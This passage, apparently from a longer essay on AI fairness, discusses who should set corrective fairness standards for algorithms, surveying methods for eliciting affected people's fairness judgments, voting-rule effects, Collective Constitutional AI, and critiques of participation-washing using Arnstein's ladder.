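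They answer the charge of redundancy by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. They concede that if a democratically legitimate law expressly allows something, then at least in principle no further democratic decision is needed. The EU's AI Act does not specify a fairness metric, so their reply succeeds on this point. But it does not show that affected people should choose the metric, because elected politicians could also do so.

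The objection about resources is harder to answer. Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to organise, so those who do participate may be relatively well off. Payment helps, but Wielinga and Buijsman accept that some people, such as benefit claimants who are too ill to work, cannot take part at all. Someone else then has to represent them.

The last objection depends on what participation is for. If its purpose is to stop discriminatory hiring, an inspector with access to the data might do better than a panel of applicants. Wielinga and Buijsman think effective representation of oppressed groups would probably help, but they offer little evidence and argue mainly from how people should relate to one another. They follow the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their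 actions and they have no such power in return. On this view, an applicant with no influence over a hiring model has a complaint even if the model treats her well.

Wielinga and Buijsman also appeal to experiments on how people judge procedures. In one, explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make participants think it fairer. They did think it fairer when groups could discuss and change the division, although 80% of groups left it as it was. The researchers measured whether people found the procedure fair, which is closer to acceptance than to legitimacy. The participants may also have discovered that they could not improve on the algorithm's division, as Wielinga and Buijsman admit.

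*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) classifies eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, while accepting that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich also accepts democratic control, but he wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government instead of widening participation. In Amsterdam, this could have meant a vote by the elected council on the model and its metric before the pilot. The vote would have fixed the worst gap in authorisation, but it would have given welfare applicants little more influence than anybody else, because they are a small part of the electorate.

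### Wong's procedure for disagreement

Giving affected people more influence does not settle what to do when they disagree. Suppose a bank could approve more minority applicants by accepting more defaults. Applicants might want the change, while depositors might worry about their savings. Minorities can also disagree with each other. One group might want lenders to record ethnicity to help detect discrimination, while another, with a history of persecution, might fear any such record. The all-affected principle includes all of these people but does not determine how to weigh their claims.

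Wong's proposal adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare, where no budget can meet every reasonable claim and people disagree about which to meet first. He thinks fairness metrics raise the same problem, because mathematics prevents a system from satisfying every reasonable metric. A fair procedure can then make a decision legitimate even for people who would have preferred another. It has four conditions:

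1. Publicity. The decision-maker publishes the fairness metric and the reasons for it. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language which groups will gain and lose, and that a choice without such an explanation is illegitimate.
2. Relevance. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people who seek mutually justifiable terms would accept as relevant.
3. Revision and appeal. People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
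4. Regulation. A public body makes sure that decision-makers meet the other conditions.

The relevance condition is the weakest, because Daniels and Sabin do not define a fair-minded person. Wong therefore uses a replacement from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Any choice creates losers, so decision-makers must choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. They compare individual complaints and may not override them with impersonal gains such as overall efficiency.

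This makes a difference in Amsterdam. The savings to residents total millions of euros, but when people are compared one at a time, a resident's loss of €3 is trivial next to an unjustified home visit. The bank's case depends more on the facts. If fairer lending would slightly reduce the interest on savings, a refused applicant probably has a stronger complaint than the depositors, but the depositors have the stronger complaint if they could lose their savings.

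If the two minorities have equally serious complaints, Badano's condition does not determine which should prevail. Wong admits that it supplies no standard for deciding between competing claims. He also warns that a procedure built on argument can exclude people who express themselves in other ways, and that the search for agreement can suppress differences. He suggests making room for storytelling and rhetoric, as Young proposed.

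Wong's procedure gives affected people a stronger right to hear reasons than to decide. A company could meet all four of its conditions and still make the final choice itself. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, had already argued that decision-makers owe justifications to the people their systems evaluate. Wong also requires that people be able to challenge the decision under public supervision, and that the process include an exchange of reasons and not just a count of preferences. Exchanging reasons is a good way to expose weak arguments, but if people still disagree afterwards, somebody needs the authority to choose.

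### People whom nobody can identify yet

Amsterdam could not have consulted the people its pilot would wrongly flag, because nobody knew who they would be. It could consult current benefit recipients, who resemble future applicants, but those who had learned to deal with the welfare office might worry less about paperwork than first-time applicants.

Some people do not know that they belong to an affected group. Wong points out that algorithms can find patterns that create new kinds of discrimination, unrelated to familiar characteristics such as race or sex. For example, a model might disadvantage people who have moved house often. These people have no association to represent them, and they may never learn what they have in common.

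Representatives can speak for some of these people in advance, but nobody can anticipate every group, so the standard has to remain open to revision. A group that becomes visible only after a system is in use can then have its say, provided that somebody monitors the results. A panel that met once and dissolved would leave that group with nobody to approach.

### Communities that disadvantage their own members

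Wong assumes that the preferences of the groups in his procedure are all morally justifiable, but some are not. Suppose a village savings group helps to design a model for small loans, and most members think a married woman's application should depend on her husband's record. The all-affected principle gives a say to individuals, not just communities, so the wives have their own claim to influence. Wielinga and Buijsman would also want separate representation for groups that suffer oppression, because a majority vote may not protect them.

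That helps if the women object, but they may have learned to accept the rule. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when poor or unjust conditions have shaped it, so that it may understate what a person is owed. The economist Amartya Sen often cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Widows had a very hard life in Bengal at the time, so they were unlikely to be that much healthier and had probably come to expect less.

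If affected people expect too little, a standard that reflects their wishes may preserve the injustice it should correct. Martha Nussbaum's 2000 book *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India. Women there did heavy work for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion, and Jayamma did not protest. If an employer had asked her to approve a promotion model, she might have approved one that never promoted women. This possibility seems to favour a standard from outside, such as the one Nussbaum offered in the book.

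Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten central capabilities, meaning things that every person should have a real opportunity to do or be:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee everyone at least a minimum of each capability on her list. The last item includes the right to seek work on an equal basis with others, so Jayamma's silence would not excuse the employer. Nussbaum describes the list as open to revision and leaves each country to specify the details through its own politics.

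Sen, who also thinks in terms of capabilities, objected in a 2004 article, *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, to a single fixed list that theorists choose without public discussion. He accepts lists in general, but different purposes call for different ones, and discussion can change what people understand and value. Women who compare their pay with men's, for example, may stop seeing the difference as natural. But public discussion can correct adapted expectations only if the people who hold them can take part without fear, and Jayamma might have lost her job by speaking up.

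The philosopher Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and could examine it. An outsider who suspects that a preference meets this description has to investigate it with the person concerned. Jayamma may have thought that women deserved less, or she may have known that protest would get her dismissed, in which case she was judging soundly among bad options. Khader also wants people from different cultures to jointly develop a minimal idea of flourishing.

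Khader's approach seems the best of the three for setting a corrective standard, because it starts the inquiry from an outside idea of what people are owed without treating that idea as the final answer. Nussbaum's list is still useful as a warning that something may be wrong, but it cannot replace the inquiry, partly because it is too general. "An equal basis" in hiring could mean equal selection rates, equal error rates or equally reliable scores, so experts applying the list would still have to choose a metric.

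Khader is mainly concerned with people's choices about their own lives, but a corrective standard also binds others. Jayamma may decide not to contest her own pay, but that doesn't give her the right to waive equal treatment for the woman beside her. A panel of affected people should therefore be able to ask for more protection than the law requires, but not to give up what the law guarantees to others. The drawback is that a protection can make loans more expensive, and some of the people it covers might have preferred cheaper ones.

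### Whether experts' expectations are any less adapted

Experts' circumstances also shape their expectations. The designers of the health-risk tool treated cost as a measure of need, as the rest of their industry did. Curto and Comim cite a finding that none of the 100 leading universities and companies in AI publishing was in Africa or Latin America. Young's account of oppression includes a dominant group's tendency to mistake its own experience for the norm, and people who have never had a welfare investigator visit their home may underestimate how much of a burden it is.

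Affected people who live in poverty can learn to ask for too little for themselves, while experts in comfortable positions can come to see other people's losses as acceptable. Experts have some protection because colleagues check their work and can repeat their measurements. These checks catch factual errors better than they catch assumptions about how much inequality is tolerable, since the colleagues may hold the same assumptions.

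Circumstances shape everyone's expectations, so if that disqualified people from setting a standard, nobody could set one. It makes more sense to ask both sides Khader's question of whether they would keep their expectations if they had better information and a real chance to reconsider. The health-risk tool's manufacturer reconsidered its choice of label, but only after outsiders brought it the evidence.

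## Methods for turning affected people's judgments into a standard

An institution that wants affected people to help set its standard has to turn their opinions into something engineers can build. People might ask it to "be fair to newcomers", but engineers need to know which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap between them to tolerate. Researchers call this translation fairness elicitation. They have tried inferring a metric from people's reactions to examples, modeling each person's judgments and combining the models' outputs by vote, helping people choose metrics themselves, and asking the public to write principles for a chatbot.

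### Inferring a metric from choices between examples

Most people have never heard of a false discovery rate, but they can say whether a set of decisions seems unfair. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to infer a fairness metric from such judgments. They recruited a hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge predictions of crime, and another hundred to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcomes of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

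People's answers about which of two algorithms is more discriminatory can reveal which fairness standard they prefer. In an invented example, two of five women and four of five men will reoffend, and each algorithm makes two mistakes. Algorithm A flags three women and three men, but misses one of the men who will reoffend. Algorithm B flags three women and all five men, so it misses no reoffenders. Someone who calls B more discriminatory seems to want the same share of each group flagged, which is statistical parity (often called demographic parity). Someone who objects to A seems to want equal false negative rates, because the only reoffender A misses is a man.

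Because one answer is weak evidence, a program estimated how likely each of four metrics was to explain a participant's choices and updated those estimates after every answer. It then picked the question that would best distinguish between the metrics that were still plausible. This took at most 20 questions per person, whereas random questions would have taken at least 600 in the researchers' simulations.

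Statistical parity was the best match for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected most people to want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

The display may explain part of this result. Participants could see at a glance who was flagged, but to compare error rates they had to check each prediction against what happened. One participant whom the program matched with statistical parity complained that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend, but didn't mention who actually reoffended. In a smaller test, the screen showed the calculated metrics, and statistical parity still matched 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues describe both results as a majority, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

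The program could also find only metrics that the researchers had listed. When they replaced statistical parity with other group metrics, the program could not confidently match most participants to any metric. The participants had no personal stake in the predictions either, and 74% of them were liberals, compared with 33% of Americans.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that research of this kind assumes people are good judges of what is fair and uses their answers as a "ground truth" for testing metrics. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. A survey can't establish that claim, because it is about what ought to happen. The objection is weaker if the answers count as votes instead of evidence about what is fair, but then the voters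 should be the people the system affects, rather than whichever online workers take the survey.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

A single metric may be too crude for a decision that depends on several things. 412 Food Rescue, an American charity, has to decide which organisation gets each food donation. Choosing a nearby one saves volunteers time, but one further away may serve people who need the food more. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) cites earlier research on this problem in which people disagreed about whether efficiency, equality or equity made an allocation fair.

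*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gave people involved with a food charity a vote on where each donation should go, without asking them to consider every donation themselves. The 23 participants were three of the charity's employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. Each participant compared pairs of possible destinations and chose which should get the food. A learning program used the answers to model that participant's preferences. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible destinations, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a recommendation.

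*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. It also reports that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness. The method spares people from choosing a metric in the abstract, because they only have to judge cases like those the charity handles.

This method has drawbacks, though. The resulting standard is spread across 23 models, so an outsider who wants to challenge it has no single metric or tolerated gap to dispute. The models can use only the features that the researchers included in the comparisons, so a participant's model could not reflect anything else she cared about. The models' votes also reflect what people thought when they answered, even if those people have since changed their minds.

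Somebody also has to decide how much each group's votes count. If each person had one vote, the eight recipients would have more than a third of the total and the three employees about an eighth. Recruiting ten more donors would then change where the food goes, even if nobody's opinion changed.

### How the counting rule picks the winner

The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. They chose it because a model of a person's preferences contains errors, and the Borda count is more likely than some other rules to pick the same winner despite them. But the counting rule also affects which option wins when every ranking is accurate.

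Suppose a city asks 100 people to choose a metric for a model that flags welfare applications for investigation. The panel has three groups, and the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current applicants | 40 | Statistical parity | Equal false positive rates | Equal false discovery rates |
| Other residents | 35 | Equal false discovery rates | Equal false positive rates | Statistical parity |
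| People wrongly investigated before | 25 | Equal false positive rates | Equal false discovery rates | Statistical parity |

The same 100 opinions produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. In a plurality vote, which counts only first choices, statistical parity wins with 40 votes. Under the Borda count, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. Statistical parity gets 80 points, equal false discovery rates get 95, and equal false positive rates win with 125. If the city instead holds a run-off between the two metrics with the most first choices, equal false discovery rates beat statistical parity by 60 votes to 40.

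Plurality is easy to understand, a run-off prevents a metric that most people rank last from winning, and the Borda count rewards an option that nobody ranks last. Choosing between these rules means deciding what counts as a fair compromise, so the counting rule is part of the corrective standard. The organiser usually chooses the rule, and may already know roughly how people will vote.

Whoever writes the list of options has similar power. Suppose the organiser adds a fourth option, a version of equal false discovery rates that tolerates a slightly larger gap, and everyone ranks it just below the original version. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one. The original version now gets 195 points and equal false positive rates get 190. Adding the fourth option has changed the winner, even though nobody prefers it to the original and nobody has changed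 their mind about the other three.

### Applicants choosing metrics for a credit model

Since 2025, researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu have published three studies that take a more direct approach, explaining the metrics to people and letting them choose. All three use a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records and a simple model that rates applicants' credit as good or bad and was right on about 76% of test cases. The participants had no training in AI and stood in for the people such a model might score, but the model did not score any of them.

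Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2025, recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47. In an hour-long individual session, each used an interactive tool that explained eight metrics with charts and individual cases. They ranked their top three and set the largest gap they would accept. Three of the metrics proved most popular as first choices:

- Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as savings or employment. Seven participants ranked it first.
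- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person get the same result if a characteristic such as gender were different. Six ranked it first.
- Consistency requires that people with similar records get similar results. Five ranked it first.

Two participants could not choose between counterfactual fairness and consistency, so the researchers counted both. Nobody ranked ordinary statistical parity first, although it had matched most participants' judgments in a 2019 study. This does not show that opinion had changed, because the earlier study took place in a different country, concerned crime and cancer, and offered none of these three metrics. How participants were asked could account for much of the difference.

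The participants also disagreed about how much inequality to tolerate. Their limits for gaps between groups ranged from zero to 30 percentage points and averaged about nine. Most thought perfect equality was impossible, while a few refused to accept any gap.

The researchers then split the participants into three teams, separating those with similar preferences, and asked each team to reach a decision that all its members could approve.

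The first team decided by majority vote until two metrics remained and the vote split three to three. One member objected that group metrics could favour one of two applicants with the same income because of that applicant's group. The Trump administration objects to disparate-impact law on similar grounds. Another member feared that looking only at individuals would ignore inequality between groups. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and to check counterfactual fairness if somebody complained.

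The second team's members all explained their choices, but none changed their mind. They tried voting but would accept only a unanimous result. They settled on conditional statistical parity, followed by both individual metrics. Two members dominated the third team's debate, and the team put counterfactual fairness first.

Each team therefore ended the conflict by adopting more than one metric. This is a reasonable compromise between people, but it may not work in a model, because improving one metric can make another worse. Ranking the metrics helps only if the ranking also specifies how much of a lower-ranked metric to give up for a higher-ranked one. The researchers also encouraged compromise by asking for unanimity. They planned to use the Borda count only if a team could not agree, and using it might have produced a single winner.

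### Choosing the groups and the tolerated gap

The first study fixed the characteristics to check as age, gender and foreign worker status. *I think this is fair*, the next study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), let 30 participants choose from all 20 features in the data. The participants were aged 21 to 76, and 14 had applied for a loan before. In sessions of nearly two hours, they selected and ranked the features they thought mattered for fairness, chose a metric and a maximum gap for each, and then reconsidered their ranking.

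The researchers analysed the answers of 26 people and left out four others who thought fairness meant basing decisions on the features that show whether someone can afford a loan. This made the results easier to compare, but it excluded people who disagreed with the study's idea of fairness.

The remaining participants chose about six features each. Gender and foreign worker status came up 21 times and age 20 times, but 15 people also wanted to check whether the model treated people differently based on whether they had registered a telephone number. Twelve chose the number of dependants, a feature related to the gap for parents that Amsterdam's tests missed. Every feature except loan size appeared on somebody's list.

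Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. In the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, they chose counterfactual fairness 31 times and a metric of their own 28 times, usually a combination of existing ones. They never chose ordinary statistical parity. Ten participants changed their priorities during the session, so even a careful answer may be provisional.

Participants set strict limits. Those who applied counterfactual fairness to age, for example, would accept a deviation of 6% on average. Luo and colleagues contrast such limits with the 20% deviation they attribute to American law, but the comparison is misleading for gaps between groups because the four-fifths rule concerns a ratio, while participants were setting limits on differences. If a lender approves 10% of one group and 4% of another, the difference is six points, but the impact ratio is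 0.40, far below four-fifths.

Participants also set these strict limits without having to say how much accuracy or money a lender should give up to meet them, the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. Someone who asks for a gap of 3% might accept 8% on learning that the smaller gap would make loans more expensive for everyone. The study therefore shows which groups, metric and gap participants chose, but not how much they thought a lender should give up or whether they thought the model should be used at all.

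### Criteria in people's own words

Showing people a list of metrics can lead them to answers they would not have thought of themselves. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 18 new participants to explain what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. A researcher and a software tool then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

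The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied an existing metric, eight combined existing metrics, and six set out new ways to measure outcomes. The other 18 concerned how the model worked rather than whom it approved. For example, one participant wanted credit history to count most and gender and age not to count at all, a preference nobody could have expressed by choosing from the eight metrics.

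Some participants drew on their own experience. One immigrant whom a lender had rejected wanted to protect others from bias based on nationality. More often, participants tried to imagine what might happen to other people. One decided that the model should protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, the group researchers usually compare with everyone else in this dataset.

The most common idea, keeping certain features such as gender out of the model's training, is also the one most likely to backfire. Nine participants wrote criteria that did this, and one asked whether it would be fairer "to just not collect it at all". Amsterdam left nationality out of its first model, but the model was still biased against non-Western applicants. The city found this out only because it had kept the data.

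Counterfactual fairness, which was popular in the earlier studies, has the same weakness in the form participants saw. The software changed one characteristic, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the prediction changed. A model that never uses nationality always passes this test for nationality, so Amsterdam's first model would have passed. More sophisticated versions estimate how a different nationality would have changed the rest of a person's record, but someone has to decide what would have changed.

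Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a test of the concepts afterwards, so they had not simply failed to follow the explanations. But people can understand a definition without knowing how it fails in practice. Before they commit to a metric, an organiser should show them a model that passes it and still treats a group badly. This would give participants relevant evidence without choosing the metric for them, although the organiser would still choose the example.

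None of the three studies can show what credit applicants in general want. The samples were small, mostly young and local, and the studies share a dataset and several researchers. The studies are better evidence that people without technical training can do the work, and that they disagree when they do it. The work is also labor-intensive. A researcher sat with each participant for an hour or more, and nine people in *I think this is fair* still said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort.

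The hardest step is combining people's judgments into a single standard. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could adopt the most popular pairings of features and metrics, let people negotiate, or search for the model that comes closest to satisfying everyone. The most popular pairings could leave out a small group with an unusual problem, and negotiation works only for a few people at a time. A search requires someone to decide how much each person's wishes count.

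### Disagreement with experts and the pull of self-interest

The Glasgow studies contrast their participants with experts, who usually check one or two legally protected characteristics with a single group metric. But no experts did the same tasks, so the comparison is with what experts do in published work, where legal duties and deadlines limit them. An expert with two hours and no deadline might also choose six features and four metrics.

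Gibin and colleagues interviewed computer scientists and social scientists, and ran a survey and workshops with members of the public, including migrants, women and LGBTQ+ people. Participants' views of fairness sometimes conflicted. For instance, a bank might want a lending system to be impartial, while its clients want it to consider their personal circumstances. Experts also disagree with one another. Luo and colleagues cite research on lending in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while loan specialists focused on individuals.

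People also tend to rate an AI system as fairer when it decides in their favour, according to earlier research cited in *I think this is fair*. Participants in the paper's own study were therefore not told whether the model would rate their credit as good or bad.

Hiding individual results makes the answers more impartial, but it removes some of what sets affected people apart. If they deserve a special say because they have more to lose, their interest in the result is part of the reason for asking them. Hiding results makes most sense when the organiser wants to know what people think is fair in general. To learn which burdens people will accept, the organiser should ask those who have borne them. A panel of only successful applicants would probably be too satisfied with the system, so the panel should include people the system has refused.

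### Public principles for a chatbot

Approval rates are of little use for judging a chatbot, because its tasks may range from answering questions about religion to helping with job applications. Its developers can instead train it on written principles. In Anthropic's method, a model compares possible answers with such principles, and training favours the answers that fit them better. Anthropic normally writes the principles itself.

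In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted the public in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and location. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person.

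Polis groups people by how they vote on statements. The organisers looked for statements with broad support across those groups, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and a comparable one on its own principles. It tested both on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that includes questions without enough information to answer. Such a question might describe an older and a younger person and ask which of them is bad with computers. A model that keeps choosing the older person scores worse than one that answers that there isn't enough information. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social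 dimensions in the benchmark, including age, disability, race and religion. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

This is good evidence that public input need not make a model more prejudiced or less capable. But researchers wrote the BBQ benchmark, so the result measures how well the public's principles met an expert standard. If participants had wanted something that is scored as bias on BBQ, following their wishes would have made the model score worse.

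Seeking broad support also works best where people already agree. Almost everyone can support the principle that a chatbot should be balanced, but the model's developers then have to decide what balance means for a particular question. The method did not produce a principle when participants were divided, such as on whether to put individual liberty or the common good first. It would probably also fail to settle a dispute between fairness metrics, because each metric helps some people at others' expense.

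A representative sample also doesn't guarantee much of a voice to the people most at risk. A minority that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, and they might vote with the majority on most statements but disagree on the few that matter most to them. People outside the United States had no vote, though the model may also describe or serve them. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

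## Participation-washing and how to recognise it

Organisers who consult affected people usually still decide which options to offer, how to count the answers and whether to follow them. A company can therefore collect hundreds of opinions, change almost nothing, and say that the public helped design its system. Critics call this participation-washing. Developers and committees often consult people because they lack the legitimacy to set a corrective standard themselves. Consulting people who have no influence doesn't give them that legitimacy, but claiming those people's support makes the standard harder to challenge.

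### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) made the best-known statement of the charge in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. They warn that machine learning could repeat a pattern from international development, where powerful agencies manufactured the consent of the communities they claimed to involve. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

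Participation as work means producing or checking the data that models learn from. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the images in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition. Debiasing also creates such work. After critics complained that datasets underrepresented some groups, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minorities, offering small rewards for a signed consent form. These people contributed to a correction but had little power over the terms.

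Participation as consultation means that designers ask people for their views in a short project, as city planners do when they hold a workshop about a new building. Some cities require such workshops before granting a permit, and experts sometimes hold them without considering the answers.

Participation as justice involves longer partnerships that give people more control, or organised resistance to a harmful system. Sloane and colleagues cite tenants of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, who successfully fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition.

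Sloane and colleagues call data work "participation" to show that developers owe data workers consent, a way to opt out, and pay. But a company could use the same label to claim 49,000 participants, so Sloane and colleagues insist on recognising the work as work.

Participation-washing occurs when an organiser uses people's involvement to justify a system those people could not really affect, or takes their labour and calls it engagement. Weak influence alone does not qualify, because a company that runs a survey, calls it a survey and takes responsibility for its own decision has not misled anyone.

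### Arnstein's ladder

Critics of participatory AI often measure participants' influence with a scale from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor urban neighbourhoods. The table lists her eight rungs from top to bottom, with invented examples for a hiring model.

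| Rung | What participants can do | Example for a hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A job-seekers' association owns and manages the model |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote or veto the officials | Job-seekers hold most seats on the board that approves it |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | The company needs their agreement to change the fairness metric |
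| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | One job-seeker sits on a board of ten |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | The company surveys applicants |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | Applicants get a notice about the model |
| 2. Therapy | Undergo treatment for their supposed failings | Rejected applicants attend a course on trusting automation |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | An advisory group appears in the publicity and decides nothing |

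Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She thought informing and consulting people could be legitimate first steps, but were a sham if officials offered nothing more. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it.

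Sherry Arnstein knew her ladder of citizen participation was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither residents nor officials agree among themselves. A high rung also doesn't show that the people who hold power represent anyone else.

### Where the influence goes

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) measured how much influence participants get in practice. They analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

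| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants influence the model, such as its features, objective or decision threshold | 8 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
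| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

A corrective standard depends mostly on the model's objective, features and thresholds, so in nine out of ten projects participants could not change the parts that determine whom the system treats worse. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a separate analysis that placed recent research on Arnstein's ladder and likewise found that most of it informs or consults participants.

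Much participation-washing comes from consulting people too late. Once a team has chosen the problem, the data and the type of tool, little remains to discuss except how the product looks. At a meeting in New Haven in the 1960s, residents asked why they had had no part in writing the city's Model Cities proposal. An official replied that they would be deeply involved once the money arrived, then called for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in city projects should therefore begin when officials commission and buy a system.

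Participants can rarely stop a project. The zero in the table may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues selected papers, since they included only those that described the design of an AI system. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI at the start, the team would probably have had no such paper to publish. The figure still fairly describes the projects that went ahead, because their leaders had defined them as AI projects before inviting participants.

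A single workshop can also become the justification for using a system everywhere. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 engaged them only once. Sloane and colleagues explain that a company may pay for consultation early on, but then expects to expand the product to new places without paying for more. Suppose tenants in one city help design a model that screens rental applications, and the company later sells it in a country with different minorities and housing laws. The new applicants have had no say, but the company can still advertise the model as co-designed with tenants.

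Finally, the organiser often selects the participants and reports what they said. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described a common approach to recruitment as "just talk to some of your friends". Other teams used stand-ins, such as teachers in place of children. This is sometimes reasonable, since a child may be legally unable to take part, but teachers could miss what bothers children about a classroom robot.

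### Participation in companies

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees knew the field, but they could describe few cases in which their own companies had involved the public. When companies did consult outsiders, they mostly asked experts for feedback on a product, and participants had no power to make decisions.

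Some interviewees were well aware of participation-washing and wanted to avoid it. They said that cost, unclear responsibility, and employers with no reason to reward the work made this difficult. One remembered a project in which the company, unhappy with what participants had said, told the team to "go back and get a different answer".

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They also read guidance from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason, which was to give agency to the people their system affects. Far more wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

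These motives affect whom companies invite. About 32% of the practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. So even if all of that 11% worked on such systems, about two-thirds of the teams that knew they affected non-users left them out. The survey found no sign that teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it.

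Companies also tended to consult people late, by testing prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said management or a customer had imposed the purpose. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the order Groves and colleagues heard about.

Two such accounts show that companies sometimes push for a convenient result, but not how often. Neither sample is representative. Kallina and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through an online research platform, and Groves and colleagues spoke mainly to people interested in participation. These people probably knew of more good examples than their coworkers did, so their shortage of examples suggests that such examples are rare.

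### Projects that participants controlled

Participation in AI can be stronger than this. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who build machine translation for African languages. Members chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas, and collected and checked the data themselves. They produced tests for translation from English into 39 African languages. But a company could use their open data to improve its products and give nothing back.

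The Māori community in New Zealand guarded against that outcome. Over ten days in 2018, speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of te reo Māori, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community refused to share the recordings with companies, and could enforce this because it controlled the data. It argued that outsiders with no connection to the language should not shape the language's future.

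A third example, the Data Cards Playbook, helps teams involve others in documenting a dataset, which can make the data better and easier to inspect. But the participants' roles were set in advance, and they can't question what anyone will use the dataset for. Good documentation would not stop someone from using the dataset to target refugees. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, which makes its warnings about corporate co-optation more notable.

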